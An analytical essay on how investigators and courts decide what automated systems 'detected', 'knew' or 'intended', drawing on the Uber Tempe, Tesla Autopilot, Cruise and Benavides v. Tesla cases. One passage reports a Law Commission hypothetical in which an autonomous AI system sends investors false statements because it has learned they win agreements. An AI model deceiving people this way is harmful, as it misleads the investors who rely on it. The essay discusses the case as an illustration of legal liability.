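# How investigators and courts attribute knowledge and intent to automated systems

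## What "detected", "knew" and "intended" mean for a machine and in law

Automated systems drive cars, trade shares, read medical scans and answer customers. When one injures someone or loses their money, an investigator or a court has to describe what happened, and tends to use verbs from human psychology. They might say the system "detected" an obstacle, "decided" to keep going or "knew" that a price was wrong. Often the verb is shorthand for a line in a computer file. But many rules of civil and criminal law apply only to someone who knew or intended something, and under those rules the choice of verb can determine who pays or goes to prison. Lawyers call it attribution when a rule or a finding treats one party's act, knowledge or intent as another's.

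Institutions examine accidents involving automated systems for different purposes. Safety investigators, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, try to find out why an accident happened so that it can be prevented from happening again, and they do not assign blame. Civil courts decide who must pay, usually based on what is more likely than not. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Regulators ask whether someone breached a duty. An investigator can therefore write "the system detected the pedestrian" without implying anything about fault, while a claimant's lawyer can use the same sentence to argue that the maker should pay.

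### Three meanings of "detected"

Take an invented car, driving itself at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a person standing in its lane. Its system log, the time-stamped record of its inputs, internal states and outputs, has four lines for the last few seconds:

```
14:02:11.20   radar return, range 46.0 m; object 217, class: unknown
14:02:12.20   object 217, class: vehicle; forecast: leaves lane
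14:02:12.90   object 217, class: pedestrian; forecast: stays in lane
14:02:13.30   braking request sent
```

When people say a system "detected" a pedestrian, they can mean any of three events. At 11.20 a sensor returned a signal from something 46 metres ahead. At 12.90 the software labelled it "pedestrian", after first labelling it "vehicle". At 13.30 the software produced an output that could trigger the brakes.

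The difference matters because the car is moving. At 12.90 it has 20.5 metres left, and hard braking on a dry road, at say 7 metres per second squared, would stop it in about 16. At 13.30 it has 14.5 metres left, and with the same braking it hits the pedestrian at roughly 17 km/h. Opposing lawyers could both quote this log accurately while disagreeing about whether "the system detected the pedestrian in time to stop". The statement is true if "detected" refers to the radar return or the label, and false if it refers to the braking request.

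It helps to use "detected" strictly, to mean registering that something is present, whether or not the system identifies it or acts on it. Classification means assigning it a label. In these terms, the car detected an object at 11.20 and classified it correctly 1.7 seconds later, but neither event establishes what anyone knew.

### The ladder of mental states

The mental state that a crime requires goes by the Latin name mens rea, "guilty mind". The standard American ranking of such states is in the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote for legislatures to borrow from. For the results of a person's conduct, its four grades come to this:

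| Mental state | What the code requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | A driver steers at a rival in order to hit him |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | A driver fleeing the police goes straight through a packed crowd, wanting only to get away |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A driver overtakes on a blind bend, aware that a car may be coming |
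| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | A driver reads a long message at speed and never thinks about the road ahead |

The code also requires a "gross deviation" from proper conduct for both recklessness and negligence. An ordinary civil negligence claim requires less, roughly a failure to take reasonable care that causes foreseeable harm.

Justice Elena Kagan gave the usual reason for the ranking in a 2021 sentencing case. According to the American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021), she described the two lower states as insufficient concern with a risk, and the two upper ones as a deliberate choice made with full awareness of the harm. Recklessness, one of the lower states, is still enough under the code when a statute doesn't specify a mental state.

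Two features of the code are particularly relevant to automated systems. First, it applies the mental state to each element of the offence separately, so an engineer can release software on purpose and be no more than negligent about the death that follows. A claim that the engineer acted intentionally must therefore specify which element was intended. Second, the phrase "practically certain" does not settle whether expecting a death somewhere in a large fleet counts as knowledge. A firm that puts a million self-driving cars on the road may be practically certain that one of them will eventually kill somebody, without knowing which car or whom. It would be odd to call this knowledge, because the same reasoning would make every maker of ordinary cars a knowing killer.

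"Intended" means much less in contract law, where intent depends on how a person's words and conduct reasonably looked to the other side. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay illustrate this with an old American case in which a man signed away his farm as a joke and had to go through with the sale. US statutes on electronic commerce go further and recognise contracts that software forms with no human watching. According to Gervais and Nay, the decision to deploy the software supplies the intent.

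### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and wilful blindness

Actual knowledge is a person's awareness of a fact, such as when a shopkeeper sees a puddle on the floor. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, awareness of the facts is enough for most crimes, though some regulatory offences also require the defendant to have known that the conduct was illegal. Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law imputes to someone because a reasonable person in that position would have had it. A shopkeeper who didn't see the puddle has constructive knowledge of it if it had been there since opening time and a reasonable shopkeeper would have walked down the aisle and seen it.

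Wilful blindness falls between knowledge and recklessness. Suppose a fleet manager hears that the firm's cars have trouble with pedestrians at dusk, thinks it is probably true, and tells the test team to stop sending him the evening reports. The US Supreme Court set out a two-part test in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent dispute about deep fryers (reproduced on FindLaw). The defendant must believe it is highly probable that the fact exists and take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. The manager meets both parts. If he had heard the rumour and done nothing, he might be reckless but would not be wilfully blind, because the Court rejected a lower court's version of the test, under which "deliberate indifference" to a known risk was enough.

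The *Model Penal Code* instead treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, with no need for any act of avoidance, unless the person actually believes that the fact does not exist. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting in the fryer case, thought it a mistake to substitute willful blindness for knowledge. "Willful blindness is not knowledge", he wrote, because a person can see a high probability of something and still conclude that it is not so. He also doubted that avoiding knowledge is always as bad as having it. Juries must infer knowledge from conduct anyway, he argued, since they cannot see into a defendant's mind, so the facts that show blindness will often show actual knowledge. For example, an order to stop the evening reports is decent evidence that the manager already knew what was in them.

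### Strict liability

Some rules require no mental state. If a defective kettle electrocutes its owner, the maker pays, however careful the factory was. European countries brought in these product liability rules from the 1980s. One reason for them, according to *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, is that they put responsibility on those in the supply chain best able to reduce the harm and insure against it.

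Criminal law also allows strict liability, which requires no proof of knowledge or intent, mostly for minor violations and under statutes where legislators clearly intended it. Under US food and drug law, a company official who had the responsibility and authority to prevent a violation but failed to do so can be guilty without knowingly taking part in it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability*.

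Gervais and Nay write that American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service, which largely ruled out strict liability and left claimants to prove a specific human's negligence. Courts in recent AI cases have begun to treat that starting point as incomplete. Even where strict liability applies, the claimant normally has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, so the parties can still dispute which line of the log counts as "detected" when nobody's knowledge matters.

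### Whose mind counts

A legal person is an entity that can hold rights, owe duties and appear in court as a defendant. Human beings and companies are legal persons but machines are not, so nobody can sue or prosecute a car. According to the Law Commission, it therefore matters whether the relevant person had the required knowledge, not whether the AI system did. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of senior judges and lawyers, started from the same premise in its July 2026 statement on AI harms. As the law firm Freshfields summarises it, AI systems cannot themselves be liable, so responsibility has to fall on somebody else.

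Sometimes nobody may be criminally liable for harm that an AI system causes. The Law Commission imagines a company that hands all its communications with investors to an autonomous AI system. The system has learned that false statements lead to more agreements, so it sends them, and no employee reads them first. English law makes it a crime to make such statements knowingly or recklessly in order to induce an investment. The company knew that the system was writing to investors, but it was not aware of any particular statement. It was reckless only if it was aware of a risk that the system would send falsehoods and took that risk unreasonably, which is hard to prove if the behaviour was a surprise or had seemed very unlikely. On those facts there might be no criminal liability, even though investors signed agreements in reliance on false statements. The Commission does not automatically treat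 this as a flaw in the law; many harms that humans cause also have no guilty party.

The civil wrong of deceit may be easier to establish. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports the Taskforce's suggestion that a person is liable for an AI-generated falsehood if they had sufficient knowledge of the representation's "parameters" and intended others to act on it, or were reckless about its truth. That seems to cover someone who set what kind of thing the system would say but never read the sentence it sent. The parties will presumably dispute how much knowledge is "sufficient".

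According to Just Security, the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields developers from American criminal charges that require knowledge, which leaves prosecutors with recklessness. Recklessness is hard to prove against a manufacturer. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with it over a fatal fuel-tank fire in a Pinto, arguing that executives knew of the danger and disregarded it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

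Courts must also decide whose state of mind to examine. In disputes over trades made by computers, some judges have looked to the programmer's. Gervais and Nay would have the law judge intent functionally, from goal-directed behaviour, without making any claim about inner experience. More often the defendant is a company, which has no mind of its own to examine.

### How a company comes to know something

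Courts treat the knowledge and intent of the people who act for a company as the company's own. The old common law held that a corporation could not commit a crime. By the start of the twentieth century, the US Supreme Court saw no good reason why companies should not answer for the "knowledge and purposes of their agents", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Since then, the argument has been about which people's knowledge counts as the company's.

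The narrowest rule attributes only senior management's knowledge and intent to the company. Under the Model Penal Code and many state codes, the misconduct of junior staff is not always enough to make the company guilty. US federal law is broader and imputes to the company the knowledge and intent of any employee who acts within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company had expressly forbidden the act. If a junior engineer learns at work that the pedestrian-detection software fails at dusk, the federal rule can attribute that knowledge to the company immediately, while a senior-management rule may not do so until someone tells senior management.

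Knowledge may also be divided among a company's employees. An engineer might know that the software fails at dusk but think the cars run only at midday, while a scheduler knows that they run until midnight but has never heard of the fault. Some courts have added up what employees knew and attributed the total to the company. By that reasoning, this company would know that it is sending cars out in conditions they cannot handle. In a 1987 prosecution of the Bank of New England, the judge told the jury that if three employees each knew one facet of a reporting rule, "the bank knows them all". The appeals court approved, and thought such an instruction necessary for large companies that divide their work into compartments.

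Other courts have resisted pooling employees' knowledge. In *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010), the D.C. Circuit threw out a civil fraud judgment, with damages of nearly $2 million before trebling, because the trial judge had told the jury to combine what all the employees knew. The appeals court objected that this let a claimant build a fraud case from innocent knowledge held by people who had never spoken to one another, which would turn a simple failure of communication into a knowing lie. It called the result "loose constructive knowledge".

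Combining what different employees knew is even harder when the aim is to prove a company's intent. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, conclude that courts have generally rejected the idea that innocent pieces of knowledge can together make a guilty purpose. They work at Covington & Burling, a firm that defends companies, so this reading suits their clients, but the leading case supports it. The bank's guilty intent in that case came from particular staff, notably a head teller who knew that a report was due and chose not to file it, and the D.C. Circuit has distinguished the case on the same ground. Federal prosecutors also seem to be retreating from combining employees' knowledge in this way. In December 2025, senior Justice Department officials said that they would generally pursue a company only when they had enough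 evidence to charge an individual too.

A company that deliberately keeps the engineer and the scheduler apart still takes a legal risk. The D.C. Circuit accepted that a structure that stops a company from learning the truth can itself be evidence of deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard, and Nyquist and colleagues warn about this.

Under all these rules, a company can know something only through people. If a manufacturer's servers hold ten thousand log files like the one above, and no employee has opened them or heard what is in them, the company does not actually know their contents. A claimant can still argue that a reasonable manufacturer would have looked, and a prosecutor can argue that someone deliberately avoided looking.

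## Crash and defect investigations of automated driving

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The system was driving, and an Uber employee, the "vehicle operator", sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber gave the NTSB the system's data for the whole trip, and the board published the last ten seconds almost line by line. Anyone can therefore compare what the software recorded with what investigators and journalists later said it saw.

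### How the software lost the pedestrian's path

The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains how the software handled objects on the road. The software detected them by radar, camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and classified each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It predicted where an object would go next from a typical goal for that class (a vehicle would normally follow its lane) and from the object's tracking history, the places where the sensors had already located it.

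Path prediction had a serious weakness. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new. An object labelled "other" had no goal either, so the software assumed that it would stay where it was. Herzberg's label kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No path; not in the car's way |
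| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static; not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static; not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
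| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around it no longer possible; emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | | Impact at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Until 1.2 seconds before the crash, whenever the software predicted any movement by the pedestrian, it predicted that she would travel along the road beside the car, because vehicles and bicycles usually do that. She was walking across the road, and her successive positions would have shown this, but the software discarded them each time it gave her a new label.

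A steady label of "pedestrian" might have been enough for the software to predict that Herzberg would cross. The software gave pedestrians no goal if they were away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing from their measured speed and direction for as long as the label held. It never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian, and the NTSB's explanations are not quite consistent. In the factual part of its report, the board wrote that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalkers. In the analysis, it wrote that the software could identify pedestrians but would not expect them to jaywalk, and it attributed the missing label to the general difficulty of identifying objects. The difference could matter a good deal in court, because leaving out jaywalkers would be a choice that somebody at Uber made,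 while a wrong label may be an unintended error.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared and made it wait one second before braking at all, so that it could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when this delay began. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the crash after the delay, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gently rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. Because of these restrictions, the car never made an emergency stop.

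The one-second delay accounts for less of the crash than it seems to, because Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up. At the limit of 5 metres per second cubed, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, and the car had only 1.2 seconds left. By a rough calculation, braking immediately under those limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35. The software had already lost the useful time during the four seconds when it kept discarding her positions.

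Uber later removed the delay, let the braking build up four times as fast and made the software keep an object's history when its label changed. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* from the same investigation, Uber said the new software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran the simulation itself, and the new version had other changes, but it used the same sensor data. This suggests that the sensors had supplied enough information and that the fault was in how the software used it.

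### "Registered", "detected" and "saw"

The NTSB changed the verbs it used to describe the system as the investigation went on. The *Preliminary Report*, published two months after the crash, states that the system "first registered radar and LIDAR observations" of Herzberg about six seconds before the collision. In the final report, the system "detected the pedestrian". In the technical report, it "sensed" her and later "recognized an emergency situation".

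"Registered observations" is the most careful of these phrases because it describes little more than a signal arriving. "Detected the pedestrian" is accurate in the strict sense of "detected", but the word "pedestrian" comes from the investigators, who knew what the object was. The phrase correctly identifies the object, but the system had recorded it as "vehicle" at that moment.

The press mostly used the verb "saw". In the headline of Krisher's Associated Press story, *Feds* (2018), the SUV "saw pedestrian, did not brake", and Fortune ran Bloomberg's story as *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018). The car website The Truth About Cars was more cautious and put the verb in quotation marks in *NTSB Releases Preliminary Report on Fatal Uber Crash* (2018). Digital Trends used the same preliminary report but ran what looks like the opposite headline,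 that the car "did not recognize" the pedestrian.

Both headlines are defensible, since one describes the radar return and the other describes the labels. But they suggest different kinds of failure. A human driver who sees a woman in the road six seconds ahead and carries on looks reckless or worse, while one who fails to recognise her looks careless or unlucky. Neither comparison fits software that registered an object, tracked it until the collision and kept predicting that it would stay out of the car's lane.

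The early headlines also relied on facts that the NTSB later revised. In May 2018 it reported that, according to Uber, the car did no emergency braking under computer control, and that the system was not designed to alert the operator. In its final report, the NTSB said that the system could brake hard in some emergencies and had sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. When the board released its documents in November 2019, Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had not programmed the car "to recognize and react to jaywalkers". That is a better summary than "saw", though it does not distinguish the missing label from the missing goal.

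### Why the NTSB named the operator as the cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five.

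The board found that Uber contributed to the crash because it had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, oversaw its operators ineffectively, and had no adequate way to address the complacency that develops when people supervise a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also found that Herzberg contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona contributed through its weak oversight of testing.

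The final report's choice of verbs may have favoured this ranking. It states that the system "detected the pedestrian" and that the operator's distraction led to "her failure to detect the pedestrian in time", but it uses "detect" in two senses. The system received a radar return and labelled it "vehicle", while the operator would have had to realise that a person was in the road. The system also failed by that standard, though a quick reader would conclude that only the operator had failed.

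I would not put much weight on the wording, though, because the ranking follows more directly from who had which job.

Uber's design relied on the human operator to handle emergencies. The NTSB reasoned that developers expect an experimental system to fail, so safety depends on the backups. On that view, a software error is hardly a cause, because the operator was there to catch such errors. The board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

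A similar counterfactual counts against Uber. The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radar could interfere, and the brakes were not designed to prioritise between competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road with its braking system switched on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the simulations itself and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, restaged the crash on a track with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed significantly. The NTSB criticised the decision to disable the braking but did not name it in its statement of causes. Whether the operator's lapse was a bigger cause than that decision depends on a view about who should have prevented the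 crash, not on anything in the log.

The investigation also found evidence of what people at Uber knew. Operators told investigators that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing mid-block, and Uber's training covered jaywalkers, although its software did not allow for them. Uber also filmed its operators, but supervisors said they rarely watched the recordings. A claimant could call this constructive knowledge, since a reasonable company would have watched them. Wilful blindness would require evidence that someone deliberately avoided the recordings, and the NTSB reported none. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, came closest to the language of fault when he wrote separately that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

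Prosecutors charged only the operator. In 2019, a county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### "Noticed" in the Williston crash

Two years before the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model S drove under the side of a lorry's trailer near Williston, Florida, at 74 mph, killing its driver. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance software, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. In a statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016), Tesla wrote that "neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed" the trailer's white side against a bright sky, so neither braked.

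"Noticed" implies that the software and the driver were both observers, and that the same glare kept them from seeing the trailer. *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, instead describes limits in what the system could detect. Tesla's automatic emergency braking worked only if the camera and radar agreed on a target. The camera's software relied on a large set of images of the backs of vehicles, so the side of a trailer would not count as what NHTSA called a "true" target. The radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, but the truck was crossing the car's path.

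The system might well have failed to brake even under a grey sky, although the bright sky may have made things worse. NHTSA tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track with an artificial vehicle crossing in front of them, and neither responded effectively. It also asked a dozen manufacturers, and none said that its products up to the 2016 model year were designed to brake for crossing traffic. CarAdvice's *Fatal Tesla Autopilot crash due to ‘over-reliance on automation, lack of safeguards’* reports that the NTSB similarly found that Autopilot had worked as programmed, because Tesla had not designed it to recognise a lorry crossing from a side road.

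The word "noticed" makes the failure sound like a lapse, while "not designed to" traces it to a decision people made beforehand. Tracing a failure to design can help or hurt the manufacturer. NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2017 without identifying a defect, largely because the systems had performed as designed and the driver was supposed to be watching. The lorry should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds.

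Eight months later, the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, and found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods. After a very similar crash at Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, the NTSB went further and counted Tesla's "failure to limit the use of the system" to suitable conditions as a contributing cause. By then Tesla could not say that the problem was new to it, because the board had sent it recommendations after the Williston crash.

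### "Visible to an attentive driver"

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot again in August 2021, after a series of Teslas had hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier accidents. It upgraded the inquiry in June 2022, as EA22-002. The opening document, NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), analyses 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles. A collision warning came on just before impact in most of them, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact.

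That last figure shows that a log could accurately record Autopilot as "off" and the human in control at the moment of impact, even though the human had received control too late to do anything. The figure does not show that Tesla programmed the system to shift blame to drivers, because software that reaches the limit of what it can handle will often return control at about the same time as the crash. In its Williston inquiry, NHTSA accounted for these late handovers by counting crashes within 15 seconds of Autopilot use.

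Where video was available, the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds. NHTSA had detailed data for 11 of the crashes. None of the drivers took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact, although the cars recorded hands on the wheel in every case. Nine of the 11 drivers received no alert about their attention until the last minute before the crash, and four of those received none at all during that period of Autopilot use. The drivers appeared to be complying with Tesla's checks while not watching the road.

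Fortune (2022) reported the eight-second figure as the time for which drivers "should have seen" the emergency vehicles, whereas NHTSA had written that the scene "would have been visible". Fortune's paraphrase turns a statement about visibility into a judgment about what the drivers ought to have done. NHTSA had been careful to leave that judgment open, and stated in the same document that driver misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if the misuse is foreseeable from the way the system works.

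By the time it closed the inquiry in April 2024, NHTSA had reviewed 956 reported crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla had hit something in its path, and 14 people had died in those crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) takes 109 for which there was enough data and gives the time between the hazard coming into an engaged driver's view and the impact:

| Time for which the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
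|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 incidents, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react. In a partly overlapping set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

For this measurement, NHTSA needed to work out only when an attentive person could have seen each obstacle, which an analyst can often judge from video and the layout of the road. It did not need to establish what the system knew, such as when Autopilot first registered the obstacle or how it labelled it. The method resembles the test for constructive knowledge, with the attentive driver as the reasonable person. It also suits driver assistance, where the human is supposed to supervise.

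The Williston inquiry largely blamed the driver, but in 2024 NHTSA drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence. One inattentive driver can be an exception, but when hundreds of drivers crash in similar ways, and many have satisfied the car's own checks on their attention, a manufacturer can foresee the inattention and should design for it. NHTSA also compared Tesla with its competitors and called it an "industry outlier" for combining weak attention checks with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere.

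Tesla had recalled the cars, about two million of them, in December 2023. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the company's filing accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". When NHTSA closed its inquiry in April 2024, it opened another into whether the remedy worked. What Tesla knew about its drivers' inattention was also an issue in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a later civil trial over a fatal crash in Florida.

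The method has three limits. Analysts who know a crash is coming will find the hazard in a video sooner than a driver would. The sample contains only crashes, so it leaves out every occasion on which a driver looked up in time. The method also puts crashes involving two different faults in the same row of the table. Engineers would need to fix Autopilot's response if it had tracked a fire engine for five seconds without braking, but its sensing or classification if it had registered nothing.

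NHTSA also found that Tesla did not know about every Autopilot crash. Tesla received automatic crash data mostly from crashes in which an airbag or similar device had fired, and NHTSA calculated that airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police. A car also needs a working antenna and a mobile signal to send the data. A company that collects data from its whole fleet can therefore lack actual knowledge of a crash that one of its cars recorded.

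### What Cruise's car inferred and what its staff knew

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

Cruise explained the second movement in a recall notice the following month. The software had detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact, and it was supposed to pull over after a side impact to clear the lane. As in Tempe, the software had responded appropriately to an incorrect classification of an event it had detected.

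Cruise's legal trouble came from what its employees knew. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before company representatives met the mayor's staff on the morning after the crash. In meetings with officials that day, Cruise's representatives played or tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection interfered. They had intended the video to show the dragging and did not mention it aloud. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

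After California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, the state's utilities regulator, which licenses taxi services, fined the company $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. In return, prosecutors deferred the case.

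Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgment. Cruise was paying the firm, so this conclusion deserves some caution. But it is not obviously inconsistent with the later admission, because the firm judged the conduct of Cruise's leaders and staff across several meetings, while the criminal case concerned one written report. In both inquiries, investigators could ask which employees had watched the video, when they had watched it and what they then wrote, without having to decide what the taxi knew.

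### Later inquiries into detection

In more recent investigations, the suspected defect is often detection itself. In January 2025 NHTSA upgraded an investigation of BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance system, after two fatal night-time crashes into stationary cars. According to the agency, Ford had designed the system to inhibit its response to reported stationary objects when the car was travelling at 62 mph or above, in order to avoid braking for false detections. It would be misleading to say that such a system "failed to see" the car ahead, because the sensors may have registered the car and the software may not have responded, as its engineers intended.

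In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla's more advanced "Full Self-Driving" software handles sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The agency asked whether the software could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. This is a different task from detecting an obstacle. When a system detects nothing ahead, the road may be clear or the camera's view may be obscured, and the system can respond safely only if it can distinguish the two.

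NHTSA judged the software in Waymo's driverless taxis against an imagined human driver, a standard it had previously used to judge the person at the wheel. In 2024, when it began looking into the taxis' collisions with gates, chains and similar objects, it described some of the obstacles as clearly visible ones that a competent driver would be expected to avoid. Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles over such collisions in 2025.

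### What these findings can prove in court

The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law prohibits using any part of its report on an accident as evidence in a civil suit for damages arising from that accident. Herzberg's family settled with Uber within two weeks of the crash. If the case had gone to trial, the jury could not have heard that the board considered the operator the probable cause, or that it found the company's safety culture inadequate.

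Federal regulations distinguish the board's own report, which the bar covers, from its investigators' factual reports, which courts may admit. The second-by-second timeline from Tempe appears in both, so a jury could see it in the factual report, along with that report's wording, including the statement that the system "sensed" the pedestrian. The bar is also limited to civil suits for damages and to the NTSB. Whether a jury hears about NHTSA's defect findings depends on the ordinary rules of evidence.

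Even if the full timeline were admissible, a claimant would need more evidence. Investigators depend heavily on the manufacturer for data and help in reading it. Uber's chief of staff for self-driving and a Volvo director sat on the NTSB's technical group for the Tempe crash, which is normal practice because few outsiders could interpret the logs. The published table contains selected entries and shows each change of label, but not what in the sensor data caused it.

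The NTSB did not establish who at Uber decided that the software should discard an object's history, whether anyone had warned against it, or which executives understood the consequences. It did not need those answers to recommend safer testing. A claimant trying to prove what the company knew would have to look for them in internal emails, design documents and sworn testimony.

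## Civil trials over driver assistance

Juries seldom see a carmaker's internal evidence about driver assistance. Courts often dismiss lawsuits over Tesla crashes, or the company settles them (Fortune, 2025). But in August 2025, a federal jury in Miami decided *Benavides v. Tesla* after hearing what a car's computer had recorded before a fatal crash and what Tesla had learned from earlier crashes.

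### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along an unlit two-lane road near his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was on, and its cruise control was limited to 45 mph on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car up to 62 mph while Autopilot continued to steer. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

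In the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom, who heard the case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, decided which claims could go to trial. The order lists the undisputed facts. While McGee was reaching for his phone, the car "detected" a stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. It did not warn him of any of them, and it never applied its emergency brakes.

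The order also records that Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 46 metres from impact, and displayed a visual alert without giving a reason. Elsewhere in the order, the court accepts that the only alert McGee received in the last 66 seconds came at the start and warned that the cruise control would not brake. These statements are hard to reconcile, though neither side disputed them.

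### The missing record

For years, the plaintiffs, Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon, did not have the car's full record of the crash. Tesla said it did not have the data. According to The Washington Post's account after the trial, a hacker working for the plaintiffs then found the record on a chip from the car, and Tesla said in court that a copy had been on its servers all along.

The plaintiffs asked the judge to penalise Tesla for this, and she ruled on the request in the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida). In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) wrote that she had found no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case. The motion argues Tesla's side, but it cites the pages of her ruling.

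The jury nevertheless heard from three witnesses who testified only about the data, and the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla's behaviour showed "consciousness of guilt". Bloom eventually ruled that the data dispute was irrelevant to punitive damages, because nothing Tesla did with the data after the crash could have caused it. But she let the lawyers use the dispute in their closing argument to suggest that Tesla knew its product was defective.

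Tesla objected that the claims concerned the car, not the company's state of mind. The objection has some force. Hiding a record is some evidence that a company considers it damaging, but by the time of the trial the jury had the record itself, so Tesla's opinion of it could not add much.

### From "the car detected it" to "the design was defective"

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design had three defects. Drivers could use it on roads for which it was not intended, according to Tesla's own manual. It monitored drivers' attention by sensing their hands on the wheel instead of watching their faces with a camera. Its emergency braking and collision warning did not respond to hazards outside the car's lane.

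The recovered record mattered most to the third argument. Because it showed that the car had detected and labelled the Tahoe, the plaintiffs could argue that Tesla had chosen not to make the car respond. If the sensors had missed the Tahoe, Tesla could have blamed the limits of 2019 technology.

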